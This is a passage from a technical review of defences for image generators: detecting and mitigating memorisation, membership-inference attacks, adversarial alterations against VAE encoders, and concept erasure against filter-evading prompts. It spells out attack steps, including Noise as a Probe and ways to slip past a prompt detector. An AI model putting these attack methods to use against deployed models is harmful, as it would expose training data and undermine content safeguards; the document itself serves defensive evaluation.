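Random changes also spoil harmless prompts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, look for signs of copying first. (Wen also led the work on Tree-Ring.) At each denoising step, a text-to-image model usually predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt's embedding e and once with the embedding e₀ of an empty prompt. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

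ε(xₜ, e₀) + s · [ε(xₜ, e) − ε(xₜ, e₀)]

The number s sets how strongly the prompt guides the image. With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise still decides much of the layout, so different noise gives different pictures. With a memorised prompt, the model arrives at the same picture from almost any noise, so the text must be pulling much harder. The detection signal is the average size of that pull over T steps:

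d = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ε(xₜ, e) − ε(xₜ, e₀)‖

A large d suggests that the model is about to reproduce a training picture. The sampler already calculates both predictions, so obtaining d adds almost no computation.

Wen and colleagues tested the detector on 500 memorised prompts that Webster had collected for Stable Diffusion 1 and on 2,000 other prompts. After one denoising step of one image, which took 0.2 seconds, the detector had an AUC of 0.960 and caught 76% of memorised prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. After ten steps, which took 1.9 seconds, it caught 94%. An older method, which compares 16 finished images made from the same prompt, caught 52% and took 40 seconds. Partial copies give a weaker signal than exact ones, so they are easier to miss.

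Many of the flagged prompts will still be harmless. If 1.2% of prompts led to copying, as in the test with real users' prompts, a detector with these ten-step rates would flag about 11 of the 12 memorised prompts in every 1,000, plus about 10 harmless ones. That many false alarms would be acceptable if the server only adjusts flagged prompts, but not if it refuses them.

To adjust a prompt, the server changes the prompt embedding e by gradient descent to reduce ‖ε(xₜ, e) − ε(xₜ, e₀)‖ at the first denoising step. It takes at most ten gradient steps and stops once the value reaches a chosen target, which keeps the embedding close to the original meaning. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains mathematically why this should work. The prompt's effect at one step changes the partly denoised image, which changes the model's prediction at the next step even without the prompt, so weakening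 the prompt's effect at the first step also weakens it at later steps.

Wen and colleagues compared this adjustment with inserting one to eight random words into the prompt. They used Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on 120,000 pictures plus 200 others repeated 200 times each. The adjustment combined low similarity and high CLIP score better than random words did. A higher target kept the image closer to the prompt but allowed more copying. They present the results as curves and report no FID, so the effect on overall quality and variety is unclear. The adjustment takes up to six seconds and needs extra graphics memory, but the server only needs to run it on flagged prompts.

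### Changing the padding

*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) proposes a fix that needs no detector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 always takes 77 tokens (words or parts of words). If the prompt is shorter, the software fills the remaining places by repeating the end-of-text marker. CLIP, which supplies the text encoder, learns to summarise the whole sentence in that marker's embedding, so a short prompt gives the image model dozens of near-copies of the summary. All previously reported memorised prompts had fewer than 40 tokens, so each came with more than 30 of these near-copies.

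To see which embeddings matter, Kim and No replaced some of them with zeros. When they zeroed the embeddings of the prompt's own words, the images remained fairly similar to the originals, with an average SSCD score of 0.42. When they instead zeroed those of the end marker and the padding, the score fell to 0.04 and the images lost coherence.

One version of Kim and No's fix pads the prompt with exclamation marks and blanks out the end marker's embedding. The other blanks out part of the padding. Neither adds computing time. They report that both versions suppress copying without reducing quality, and that a memorised prompt again gives different pictures from different starting noise, so the defence increases variety for these prompts, unlike latent interpolation. But they measured quality with CLIP and aesthetic scores, which rate images one at a time. Because the fix changes the input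 for every customer, a company should also check FID and recall on ordinary prompts before adopting it.

Kim and No also point out that Stable Diffusion 2.1 doesn't pad with the end marker and makes far fewer exact copies. However, its developers also removed duplicates from the training data, so the difference may not be due to padding alone. Kim and No add that researchers have not yet systematically examined newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorisation, so the benefit for those models is unknown.

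Other recent methods keep the prompt but change how the model uses it. GUARD, from *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), steers denoising away from the training picture and weakens the model's attention to selected parts of the prompt. Its designers report the most consistent reduction in both exact and partial copying across two model architectures, with similar or better image quality. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes methods that delay or reverse the prompt's guidance until the model has moved away from the memorised picture. Under this report's definitions, these methods fall between input-side and output-side defences because they act during generation.

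### Does stopping copies also hide membership?

*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) points out that changing prompts during generation does nothing about memorisation during training. Even if a hospital's model no longer reproduces a patient's scan, its weights still fit that scan more closely than a new one. Membership tests measure that fit, so they may still reveal that the scan was in the training set.

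SecMI and GSA start from the scan, so the attacker doesn't need a prompt that retrieves it. With white-box access, the attacker runs the weights without the hospital's prompt defence. With grey-box access, the attacker may be able to submit the noisy scan with an empty prompt. Then e equals e₀, so the detection signal of Wen and colleagues is zero and the server doesn't flag the request.

Leaving out the prompt may not weaken the attack much. SecMI worked about as well on the Pokémon model without captions, but Duan et al. used no prompt defence in that test. Somepalli et al. and Wen et al. measured similarity to training pictures rather than membership, so the conclusion here is inferred from how the attacks work.

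A black-box attacker does have to submit prompts to the model, so changing them before generation might disrupt the attack that compares the model's responses to varied prompts. This also needs testing.

A prompt defence, like a near-copy filter, can reveal membership, for example if the server takes six seconds longer than usual to answer a memorised caption. Wen and colleagues suggest telling users which words triggered the detector so that they can rephrase the prompt, but this would directly show an attacker that the caption had been flagged. The padding fix avoids this leak because it treats every prompt the same.

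The detection signal can also help during training, where it affects the weights. Wen and colleagues leave a picture out of the current batch when its signal exceeds a threshold, which lengthens training by about 10%. This still offers no guarantee, so a hospital should run SecMI and GSA on the resulting model with every prompt defence switched off, as an attacker would.

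## Resisting inputs crafted to mislead the generator

An editing service has to accept outside photographs, and someone may have altered one so that the service returns the wrong picture. The developer can train the encoder to react less to small alterations. The server can also clean each photograph before encoding it, or correct the latent code afterwards. Researchers have tested most of these defences only on small models, where they usually make pictures blurrier and processing slower.

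### How a small alteration moves the latent code

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, were the first to state the problem, at almost the same time as Tabacof and co-authors. They imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of images. The sender uses a VAE to encode a picture of a kitten from a web page, and the receiver decodes it. If the page's owner has a copy of the VAE and has altered the picture in the right way, the receiver might instead get a request to send money to the owner's bank account. The sender and receiver can also be the same person, who stores compressed pictures and opens them later.

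A linear encoder shows how a small alteration can have such a large effect. Suppose the encoder calculates one latent coordinate as a weighted sum of the n pixel values, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the attacker may change each value by at most b. Random changes mostly cancel out. Changes whose signs match those of the weights all add up, and shift z by

b · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and b is 8 of 255 brightness levels, matched changes shift z by 3.9, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by about 0.03. Most codes drawn from a standard Gaussian lie between −2 and 2, so a shift of 3.9 can produce the code for a very different picture.

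An encoder with many coordinates computes the code z = Wx, so altering the input x by δ shifts the code by Wδ. The length of this shift is at most s‖δ‖, where the gain s is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Halving the gain therefore halves the largest possible shift for a given size of δ.

But a low gain doesn't help if the decoder makes up for it. A developer who halves the encoder's weights and doubles the decoder's gets codes that move half as far and outputs that change just as much as before. The shift matters only relative to the distance between the codes of different pictures and to the noise the encoder adds to each code. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) reports that VAEs typically tolerate larger alterations when the encoder's variance is larger and its Jacobian, the equivalent of W for a nonlinear network,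 is smaller. Variance probably helps because a noisy encoder forces the decoder to give similar pictures for a whole region of codes.

### Stronger regularisation and smoother encoders

The simplest way to get a noisier, less sensitive encoder is to strengthen the penalty that every VAE already has. A β-VAE minimises

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for image x, and KL measures how far it is from a standard Gaussian. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. With a larger β, the encoder can store less about each picture, so the decoder has to guess more of the detail.

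In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) tested their defence's effect on image quality using MNIST, FashionMNIST and ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with digits in seven colours. They measured error as the squared difference between an unaltered image and its reconstruction.

| β | MNIST error | FashionMNIST error | ColorMNIST error | ColorMNIST FID |
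|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 578.6 | 814.3 | 261.3 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 824.2 | 1,021.1 | 365.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1,485.1 | 1,457.8 | 586.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2,498.9 | 1,842.3 | 936.2 | 2.4 |

Even β = 2 raises the error on MNIST by 42%. On ColorMNIST, β = 10 raises the error to 3.6 times the baseline but hardly changes the FID. FID compares sets of images rather than each output with its original photograph, so an editing service that tracked only FID would miss most of the damage.

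The protection is also unreliable. Kuzina and colleagues measured it by the structural similarity between the reconstructions of the clean and the attacked image, where 1 means identical. With changes of up to 0.2 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a β-VAE raised the similarity from 0.36 to 0.50 on MNIST but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.41 on FashionMNIST. For ColorMNIST, their main table lists 0.50 and their appendix 0.38, compared with about 0.19 for the ordinary VAE. The main table's figures match those for MNIST exactly, so the appendix is probably right. A variant called β-TCVAE puts the extra weight only on the dependence between latent coordinates. Earlier work had found it more robust, but Kuzina and colleagues saw no consistent improvement over an ordinary VAE.

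Another approach penalises the encoder's sensitivity directly. Cemgil and co-authors train "smooth encoders" by searching for the alteration that moves the encoder's distribution furthest, and adding that movement to the loss:

λ · max_δ W(q(z|x + δ), q(z|x))

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Double backpropagation, mentioned earlier, has the same aim.

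Kuzina and colleagues quote results for smooth encoders from the original publications. The attacker altered images of digits to make a classifier misidentify them from their latent codes. With an encoder trained against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the classifier was 89% accurate under attacks of that size, but only 2% accurate under attacks twice as large. Training the encoder against changes of 0.2 raised accuracy under the larger attacks to 87%. A developer therefore has to decide in advance how strong an attack to prepare for.

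The quoted reconstruction error is about 1,375, more than five times the ordinary VAE's, and the FID is 12 to 13 instead of 2.1. However, Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in the original publications, and the VAEs and test procedures may also have differed. Smooth encoders probably blur pictures, but these figures don't show by how much.

### What a certified bound guarantees

For a guarantee that also covers future attacks, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, limit the sensitivity of both networks by construction. A network has a Lipschitz constant of M if two inputs a distance d apart always give outputs at most Md apart, so M is the gain of a nonlinear network. The developer adds no term to the loss and enforces the limit in each of the network's L layers:

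1. Adjust the weight matrix until it is orthonormal, so that it can't lengthen any vector.
2. Use an activation function that sorts values within small groups, which never increases the distance between two inputs.
3. Multiply the layer's output by M^(1/L), so that the whole network has the constant M.

Let the encoder's constant be b, the decoder's a, and the encoder's noise a fixed vector σ of standard deviations. An alteration δ moves the average code by at most b‖δ‖, the noise moves it further, and the decoder multiplies the result by at most a. The chance that the output changes by more than a distance r is then at most

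a² · (b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖²) / r²

Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certificate. For every possible image, the output stays within r with probability at least p as long as

‖δ‖ ≤ (1/b) · √((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²)

Barrett and colleagues tested their bounds with r = 8 and p = 0.5. If both constants are 5 and ‖σ‖ is 0.1, the formula covers alterations of length 0.22. That is about 2 of 255 brightness levels per pixel when spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. An output change of length 8 is about 73 levels per pixel, enough to ruin the digit. The certificate therefore guarantees only that an almost invisible alteration will leave the digit recognisable at least half the time. With both constants at 10, the certified length falls to 0.05.

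In tests with actual attacks, the models resisted larger alterations than the bounds guaranteed, and larger ones than an ordinary VAE resisted. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Below 5, reconstruction quality fell too far, and above 10 the models were about as vulnerable as ordinary ones. Barrett and colleagues plot the loss of reconstruction quality in log likelihoods, so it can't be compared with the errors for β-VAEs.

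The product ab also has a lower limit. If the service reconstructs two photographs faithfully, its outputs must be about as far apart as the photographs themselves, which is impossible when ab is well below 1. A developer can therefore remove excess sensitivity, but faithful reconstruction requires some to remain.

The limits also lead the encoder to spread its codes far beyond the standard Gaussian, so when a new picture is generated from a random code drawn from that Gaussian, the code may fall where the decoder has learned little. Barrett and colleagues reduced the spread by raising β, but the same change made reconstructions worse in the β-VAE tests.

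### Adversarial training of Stable Diffusion's encoder

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right output anyway. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, did this with the VAE of Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned only the encoder and left the decoder unchanged, so that the VAE would still work with the existing diffusion model. Each training step has two parts:

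1. Search for an alteration δ, of at most 8 of 255 levels per pixel, that makes the reconstruction of x + δ as different as possible from x.
2. Update the encoder to reduce the loss

α · L_orig + L_MSE(D(E(x + δ)), x) + λ · L_LPIPS(D(E(x + δ)), x)

E is the encoder and D the decoder. L_MSE is the squared pixel error, and L_LPIPS is a perceptual distance calculated from the features of another network. Both compare the reconstruction of the altered image with the clean original. L_orig compares the new encoder with the old one on the clean image:

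L_orig = ‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖log σ² − log σ₀²‖²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the latent code, and the subscript 0 marks the original encoder. Without this term, the encoder could move its codes to places where the diffusion model has never worked.

The table gives the quality of reconstructions of unaltered images. Lower is better for FID and LPIPS, and higher is better for PSNR.

| Encoder | FID, COCO | FID, ImageNet | PSNR, COCO | LPIPS, COCO |
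|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.79 | 3.71 | 23.68 | 0.14 |
| Adversarially trained | 7.92 | 3.09 | 24.46 | 0.15 |
| Adversarially trained without L_orig | 15.46 | – | 26.55 | 0.23 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can improve image quality as well as robustness. The bottom row suggests more caution, because without L_orig the encoder had the best pixel accuracy but by far the worst FID and LPIPS, a pattern typical of blur. The full method shows a little of the same pattern, with better PSNR and slightly worse LPIPS, although its FID improved.

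The new encoder also trained on 100,000 more images than the original. The proper undefended baseline would be an encoder fine-tuned on the same images without the attacks, and it might show the same improvement in FID. The results do show that this encoder can be hardened without the heavy blur seen in small VAEs.

Lee and colleagues also trained diffusion models from scratch on ImageNet with each encoder. The FIDs were nearly equal, at 91.54 with the original encoder and 91.27 with the new one. But training lasted only ten epochs, and an FID above 90 means the images were still poor, so this result is weak evidence about fully trained models.

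In one editing test, researchers altered 100 photographs with PhotoGuard, Glaze and a similar tool called Mist. They then edited the altered and unaltered versions and measured the FID between the two sets of results.

| Tool | Original encoder | Adversarially trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

With so few images, the exact values are unreliable, but the reductions are large. Lowering the weight α from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced the FID of reconstructed PhotoGuard images from 28.5 to 19.9, but Lee and colleagues kept 0.01 to preserve quality on clean images. An attacker who has the new encoder could calculate new alterations against it, which would be a harder test than alterations made with existing tools.

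The search for δ takes ten rounds per training step, so each step needs roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Editing takes no longer than before.

The hardened encoder also affects people other than the service's customers, because it undoes the protection that PhotoGuard and Glaze give artists and photographers. A customer copying an image service might also use such an encoder to weaken RAPID or WaveGuard.

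Adversarial training can also improve the diffusion network. When a diffusion model generates an image, each step starts from the previous step's slightly wrong result, while in training the network receives correctly noised images. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trains the network to tolerate such errors, and reports that this works both for fine-tuning and for training from scratch. The study uses fairer baselines than the encoder study. One model gets the same amount of extra training without the attacks, and another trains with random Gaussian perturbations. The study measures image quality, using the FID of ordinary images generated by CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, but doesn't test whether the model resists a doctored photograph.

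### Blur against adversarial training in a face editor

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, compared an input-side and a training-time defence, both on StarGAN, a GAN that changes the hair colour, gender or age of a face in a photograph. They mainly wanted to help people spoil deepfakes of themselves, so the defences in their study protect the person making the fake. The methods would work the same way for an honest editing service.

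The input-side defence blurs every photograph before the GAN processes it. For adversarial training, they changed the GAN's loss. Normally, the discriminator D and generator G compete over

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(x, c)))

where c is the requested change, such as blond hair. In the simpler version of adversarial training, the generator receives x + δ instead of x. The fuller version also alters the images that the discriminator receives:

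log D(x + δ₁) + log(1 − D(G(x + δ₂, c) + δ₃))

The table shows how often an attacker who knew about the defence could visibly distort the output, and the average distortion after the ten-step attack. Ruiz and colleagues count a distortion of 0.05 or more as a success for the attacker.

| Defence | One-step attack succeeds | Ten-step attack succeeds | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.981 |
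| Blur | 37.6% | 89.2% | 0.133 |
| Adversarial training, generator only | 15.6% | 95.2% | 0.186 |
| Adversarial training, both networks | 17.2% | 87.6% | 0.136 |
| Generator only, plus blur | 21.6% | 61.2% | 0.099 |
| Both networks, plus blur | 10.4% | 37.2% | 0.062 |

Neither blur nor adversarial training of the generator is enough alone. Adversarial training seems to stop most attacks until the attacker takes ten steps, so testing only the one-step attack would have overstated its protection. The success rates understate the benefit of blur, which alone reduces the average distortion by 86% but leaves most outputs above the threshold. Combining the two works much better than using either alone, perhaps because blur removes fine alterations and leaves the trained network to deal with coarser ones.

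Blur works better when the attacker doesn't expect it. But Ruiz and colleagues built an attack that accounts for several types and strengths of blur at once. It succeeded against many of them, so a service shouldn't rely on keeping its blur secret.

They report no FID for edits of unaltered photographs, with or without the defences, so a generator could still score well even if a defence had made it worse at changing hair colour.

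The cost of the blur itself is easier to calculate. They used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 pixels, which multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every k pixels by

exp(−2π²σ²/k²)

After blurring, stripes 8 pixels apart keep half their contrast, and stripes 4 pixels apart keep only 6%. A small photograph would lose most of its hair and skin texture before editing began, and the generator could at best fill in made-up texture. However, Ruiz and colleagues note that a weak blur can defeat an unprepared attacker while preserving output quality.

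The model's design can matter as much as an added defence. With no defence, a 20-step version of the attack visibly distorted every output from StarGAN but only 30% of those from GANimation, another face editor. GANimation predicts a mask that selects which parts of the photograph to replace. This probably limits how far an alteration can spread. When the attacker could make changes twice as large, the success rate against GANimation rose to 84%.

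### Compressing or denoising the photograph

Like blur, JPEG compression before encoding may remove the alteration, but it also removes detail that the customer wanted to keep.

Diffusion purification tries to restore the detail. The server mixes the photograph with Gaussian noise, as in diffusion training, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise should drown out the alteration, and the model fills in plausible detail as it denoises. More noise removes stronger alterations but leaves less of the original photograph to guide the result. The server also has to run several denoising steps for every upload before the edit begins.

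*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purification lowers the FID between attacked and clean images, but that a lower FID doesn't consistently go with greater robustness. It also disputes the usual explanation that purification works by moving attacked images closer to their clean originals. A classifier needs only to recognise that a purified image shows a face, but a customer who asks for a new hair colour expects to keep the same face. An editing service should therefore measure how much purification changes each unaltered photograph.

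### Correcting the latent code

The server can also leave the photograph alone and correct its latent code. Kuzina and colleagues start from the observation that the attack misleads the encoder, while the altered photograph still looks almost the same as the original. If the decoder turns the code into a very different picture, the code must be a poor explanation of the photograph. The server can therefore search for a better one, using a Markov chain Monte Carlo method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo:

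1. Encode the uploaded photograph x to get a starting code z.
2. Calculate U(z) = −ln p(x|z) − ln p(z). The value is high if the decoder's picture differs from x, or if z is an unlikely code.
3. Give z a random push, then let it move for a number of small steps while the slope of U pulls it towards lower values.
4. Accept or reject the new code at random, with a probability that depends on the change in U and in the speed of the movement.
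5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 hundreds of times, then decode the final code.

Kuzina and colleagues prove a limit on how far the corrected code's distribution can be from the one that the encoder would have given the clean photograph. The limit has three parts:

- the distance the chain still has to go, which shrinks with more repetitions
- the encoder's own inaccuracy on clean photographs, which no number of repetitions removes
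- a part that depends on the attack and becomes negligible for very small alterations

The table compares an ordinary VAE with and without the correction. Similarity is how closely the reconstruction of the attacked image matches that of the clean image. Accuracy is how often a simple classifier correctly labels unaltered images from their latent codes.

| Dataset | Correction | Similarity, changes up to 0.1 | Similarity, changes up to 0.2 | Error on clean images | Accuracy on clean images |
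|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 0.70 | 0.36 | 578.7 | 90% |
| MNIST | Yes | 0.88 | 0.76 | 478.1 | 76% |
| FashionMNIST | No | 0.59 | 0.47 | 814.2 | 78% |
| FashionMNIST | Yes | 0.66 | 0.54 | 764.2 | 56% |
| ColorMNIST | No | 0.36 | 0.19 | 261 | 100% |
| ColorMNIST | Yes | 0.96 | 0.90 | 206 | 42% |

The correction lowers reconstruction error even without an attack, as expected, since the search looks for codes that rebuild the photograph well. But it also lowers classification accuracy on ColorMNIST digits from 100% to 42%, so Kuzina and colleagues' statement that performance on unattacked inputs does not decrease is true for reconstruction but not for classification. The classifier had learned from the encoder's average codes, and the correction moves codes away from them. Training it on corrected codes might recover some of the lost accuracy. An editing service could have the same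 problem if it changes hair or age by moving the code in directions learned from uncorrected codes.

The correction also makes reconstruction slower. Reconstructing an MNIST digit took 0.0001 seconds without the correction and 0.05 seconds with 500 repetitions. For NVAE, a much larger VAE trained on CelebA faces, the time per image rose from 0.43 seconds to 6.5 seconds with 100 repetitions and 63 seconds with 1,000. At 63 seconds each, a million photographs would take about 17,500 hours. On MNIST and ColorMNIST, more than 100 repetitions brought no further improvement, but the tests on faces used 1,000.

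Most of the tests assumed an attacker who ignores the correction. When Kuzina and colleagues let the attacker account for it, the attack became harder, though they note that more sophisticated adaptive attacks exist.

### Robust training against prompts that get past a content filter

In text-to-image models, the altered input may be a prompt worded to obtain forbidden content. A filter that refuses prompts doesn't change the images generated from the prompts it accepts. Concept erasure instead retrains the model to stop it from producing, for example, nudity or a particular artist's style. Ordinary erasure can fail when someone words the prompt unusually, so newer methods include such prompts in the retraining.

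*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training to make concept erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4 more robust. It changes the text encoder, whereas earlier erasure methods changed the denoising network. The main training takes 1,000 iterations. The study compares AdvUnlearn with eight other methods and tests it with a kind of adversarial prompt not used in training, which is a better check than repeating the training attack.

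Both this study and *AEGIS* (2026), a later method compared with AdvUnlearn on the same model, measure the loss in image quality by FID and CLIP score. The CLIP score matters here because changing the text encoder affects every prompt. Images might match their prompts less well even if they still look realistic and the FID stays almost the same.

A developer should calculate both scores on harmless prompts, with the original model as the baseline. If the test set includes pictures of the erased concept, the FID will rise simply because the model no longer makes them. Averages over harmless prompts can also hide damage to permitted subjects that resemble the erased one. A model trained not to show nudity may become worse at swimwear or anatomical drawings, so the developer should test these separately.

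### From handwritten digits to photo editors

Current image editors share the basic weakness of small VAEs. With its original encoder, Stable Diffusion edited photographs very differently once they had been altered with PhotoGuard, just as the small VAEs gave wrong reconstructions. But the loss of image quality measured in small VAEs is unlikely to be the same in current editors. The attacks on MNIST changed each pixel by up to 25 or 51 of 255 levels, whereas Lee and colleagues trained against changes of 8 levels, since larger ones are easy to notice in a photograph. A defence against such small changes can be milder and may cause less blur.

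Stronger regularisation is hard to add to an existing latent diffusion model. The denoising network has learned to work with the codes of one particular VAE, so increasing β would probably require retraining both the VAE and the denoising network. The small β-VAE tests don't account for this extra training. Lee and colleagues avoided it by keeping the new codes close to the old ones.

The certified models had only three layers per network and ten latent coordinates, and the guarantee was already weak at that size. A photo editor also runs a denoising network between the encoder and the decoder. Each denoising step could enlarge a change in the latent code, and the certificate for a VAE doesn't cover those steps. Latent correction needs the decoder's gradient at every small step, so its running time grows with the size of the decoder. The 63 seconds per face is therefore a better guide to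 its running time in an editor than the times for digits.

Of the defences discussed here, adversarial training of the encoder has the most relevant evidence, because Lee and colleagues tested it on a real diffusion-based editor. They describe the VAE of SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, as largely similar in structure to the one they tested, so the method may well work there too. Editors with a different kind of encoder need their own tests. Most current editors also take a written instruction with the photograph, and a hardened image encoder does not protect the instruction.

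## Testing a defended model, alone and with other defences

The designers of a defence usually test it at settings they chose, against attacks that already existed. A developer who has to rely on the defence needs a stricter test. The developer first sets a limit on the loss of image quality, then measures protection at every strength of the defence, using attacks designed with knowledge of how it works and checking the most exposed images as well as the average. Finally, the developer repeats the training and reports the time and the failures. Adding a second defence means testing again, because it can undo the first.

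### A quality budget and a whole curve

A quality budget is the largest loss of image quality the developer will accept, such as a rise of 2 in FID and a fall of 0.03 in recall. The developer should set it before looking at any results, because the choice of defence depends on it. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Guo and colleagues, only Adaptive Diffusion Freezing meets an FID limit of 20. At a limit of 28, weight decay also qualifies, and it protects members better.

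Testing each defence at one setting can also mislead. Running each defence at several strengths and plotting FID against attack success is better, because readers who need a different balance between image quality and protection can then use the same results. Guo and colleagues did this for weight decay, DP-SGD and freezing, but they plotted Cutout as a single point because they considered it to have no adjustable setting. Their Cutout blanked a square of 8 × 8 pixels, a sixteenth of each CIFAR-10 image, and a smaller square might have harmed image quality less.

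A curve also shows sudden changes. With half the subsets frozen at each timestep, going from 10 subsets to 20 barely changed the attacks' success and slightly improved the FID. At 30 subsets, the attacks became much less successful and the FID worsened noticeably. A developer who tried only 10 and 20 would have concluded that the number of subsets didn't matter.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, recommend adding a curve for DP-SGD with very little noise. At that setting ε is so large that the privacy guarantee is worthless, but DP-SGD can still be compared fairly with defences that have no guarantee. On CIFAR-10 classifiers that were all at least 88% accurate, a well-tuned DP-SGD protected the training images better than five such defences of similar accuracy. Aerni and colleagues used recent improvements to DP-SGD, whereas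 Guo and colleagues followed the original 2016 method, so freezing's lead over DP-SGD might shrink against a better-tuned version.

### Why a defence can stop one attack and miss another

A membership attack measures one trace that training leaves in a model, so it fails if a defence removes that trace, even though other traces remain. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, found an example when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO photographs. Their defence, which they combined with random cropping and mirroring, monitors memorisation during training and adjusts the training in response. The table compares their results with those for two of Guo and colleagues' DP-SGD models. "Advantage removed" is the share of the attack's AUC above 0.5 that the defence removed.

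| Defence and training images | SecMI AUC | Advantage removed | AUC of another attack | Advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation-aware training, COCO | 0.894 → 0.512 | 97% | Noise as a Probe: 0.911 → 0.867 | 11% |
| DP-SGD with little noise, CIFAR-10 | 0.789 → 0.538 | 87% | GSA: 0.858 → 0.745 | 32% |
| DP-SGD with little noise, satellite pictures | 0.656 → 0.514 | 91% | GSA: 0.709 → 0.665 | 21% |

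In each row, a developer who ran only SecMI would have reported near-complete protection.

Noise as a Probe exploits a flaw in how diffusion models add noise. In theory, nothing of the image remains at the last timestep. In Stable Diffusion, the image still has a weight √ᾱₜ of 0.068 there, and the model learns to use this faint remainder. The attack has three steps:

1. Run a public pretrained model's denoising in reverse on the candidate image, which gives a starting noise with traces of that image.
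2. Give this noise and the image's caption to the fine-tuned model.
3. Measure the distance between the picture that comes back and the candidate. A small distance suggests a member.

When Lian and colleagues inverted COCO images with the fine-tuned model itself, the average distance was 0.247 for members and 0.539 for non-members. With random starting noise, the averages were 0.403 and 0.496. SecMI measures the error of a single denoising step, while this attack measures the outcome of all 50, which probably explains why a defence can even out the single-step errors and still leave members easy to recognise.

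The 4.4-percentage-point drop in AUC came from combining the defence with cropping and mirroring. The defence alone lowered AUC by 3.4 points. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack still identified 17.9% of members, down from 22.9%, while the share identified by SecMI fell from 17.0% to 1.9%.

The attacker needs only finished images, so withholding the intermediate results doesn't help. But the attacker must be able to set the starting noise, so a service that draws the noise itself would block the attack without lowering image quality. Customers could then no longer reuse noise to edit pictures. The attack also weakened when Lian and colleagues replaced the COCO captions with machine-written ones, with the AUC falling to 0.635.

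### A test that needs two queries

Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, start from what a perfect denoiser would do. Given a noisy picture, it would work out which training images could have produced it and return their average, weighted by how likely each one is. They split the error of this guess into two parts:

error = (distance from the candidate to the average)² + spread of the training images around the average

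Earlier attacks measure only the distance. Suppose the training set consists of the numbers −1 and 1, and the candidate is 0. The average of the training numbers is 0, so the distance is zero and the candidate looks like a member. But the spread is 1, which shows that no training example is at 0. A photograph outside the training set can fool an attack in the same way if it is surrounded by many similar training photographs.

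The attacker estimates the spread by shifting the input slightly and measuring how the predicted noise changes. This takes one query for the original input and at least one for a shifted copy. The attack is grey-box because it needs the model's noise predictions.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Queries per image | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI, statistical version | About 12 | 0.885 | 10.5% |
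| DIME | 2 | 0.915 | 30.9% |
| DIME | 31 | 0.939 | 50.8% |

Do and Alabi left out the neural-network version of SecMI, which had reached an AUC of 0.951 and a TPR of 38% on the same model. DIME's clear advantage is therefore at low false-positive rates and low query counts. Its results on a larger ImageNet model are less convincing, because the non-members came from ImageNetV2, a separate collection. A blind baseline would show how much of those results comes from differences between the collections.

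Do and Alabi tested one defence, DP-SGD. They trained models on 1,000 CelebA faces, with no person in both the training and held-out sets. DIME's AUC fell from 0.869 without a defence to between 0.515 and 0.529 at ε = 1, 4 and 10, and all the older attacks also fell to about chance. They call DP-SGD a complete defence, but they report no FID. With private training on so few faces, the models may have learned too little to leak much. The test set also had only 500 non-members, so a 1% false-positive rate means five false alarms, too few to distinguish ε = 1 from ε = 10.

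These results don't show how well freezing, weight decay or distillation would work against DIME. A defence designed to equalise denoising errors targets the distance, and there is no obvious reason it would also hide the spread. A developer should therefore add DIME and Noise as a Probe to the SecMI and GSA tests, and expect to replace those two later.

### Attacking with knowledge of the defence

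Because an attacker can read the paper that describes a defence, Guo and colleagues adapted GSA to freezing. Ordinary GSA includes timesteps at which the model never trained on the target image. The adapted attack uses only the timesteps at which the image's subset was active, where memorisation should be strongest.

Guo and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of knowledge. The first had the mask and the rule for splitting the images into subsets. The second also had the random seed and could reproduce the exact split. Leakage rose in both cases but stayed below that of ordinary GSA on the undefended model. The paper shows the values only in a chart.

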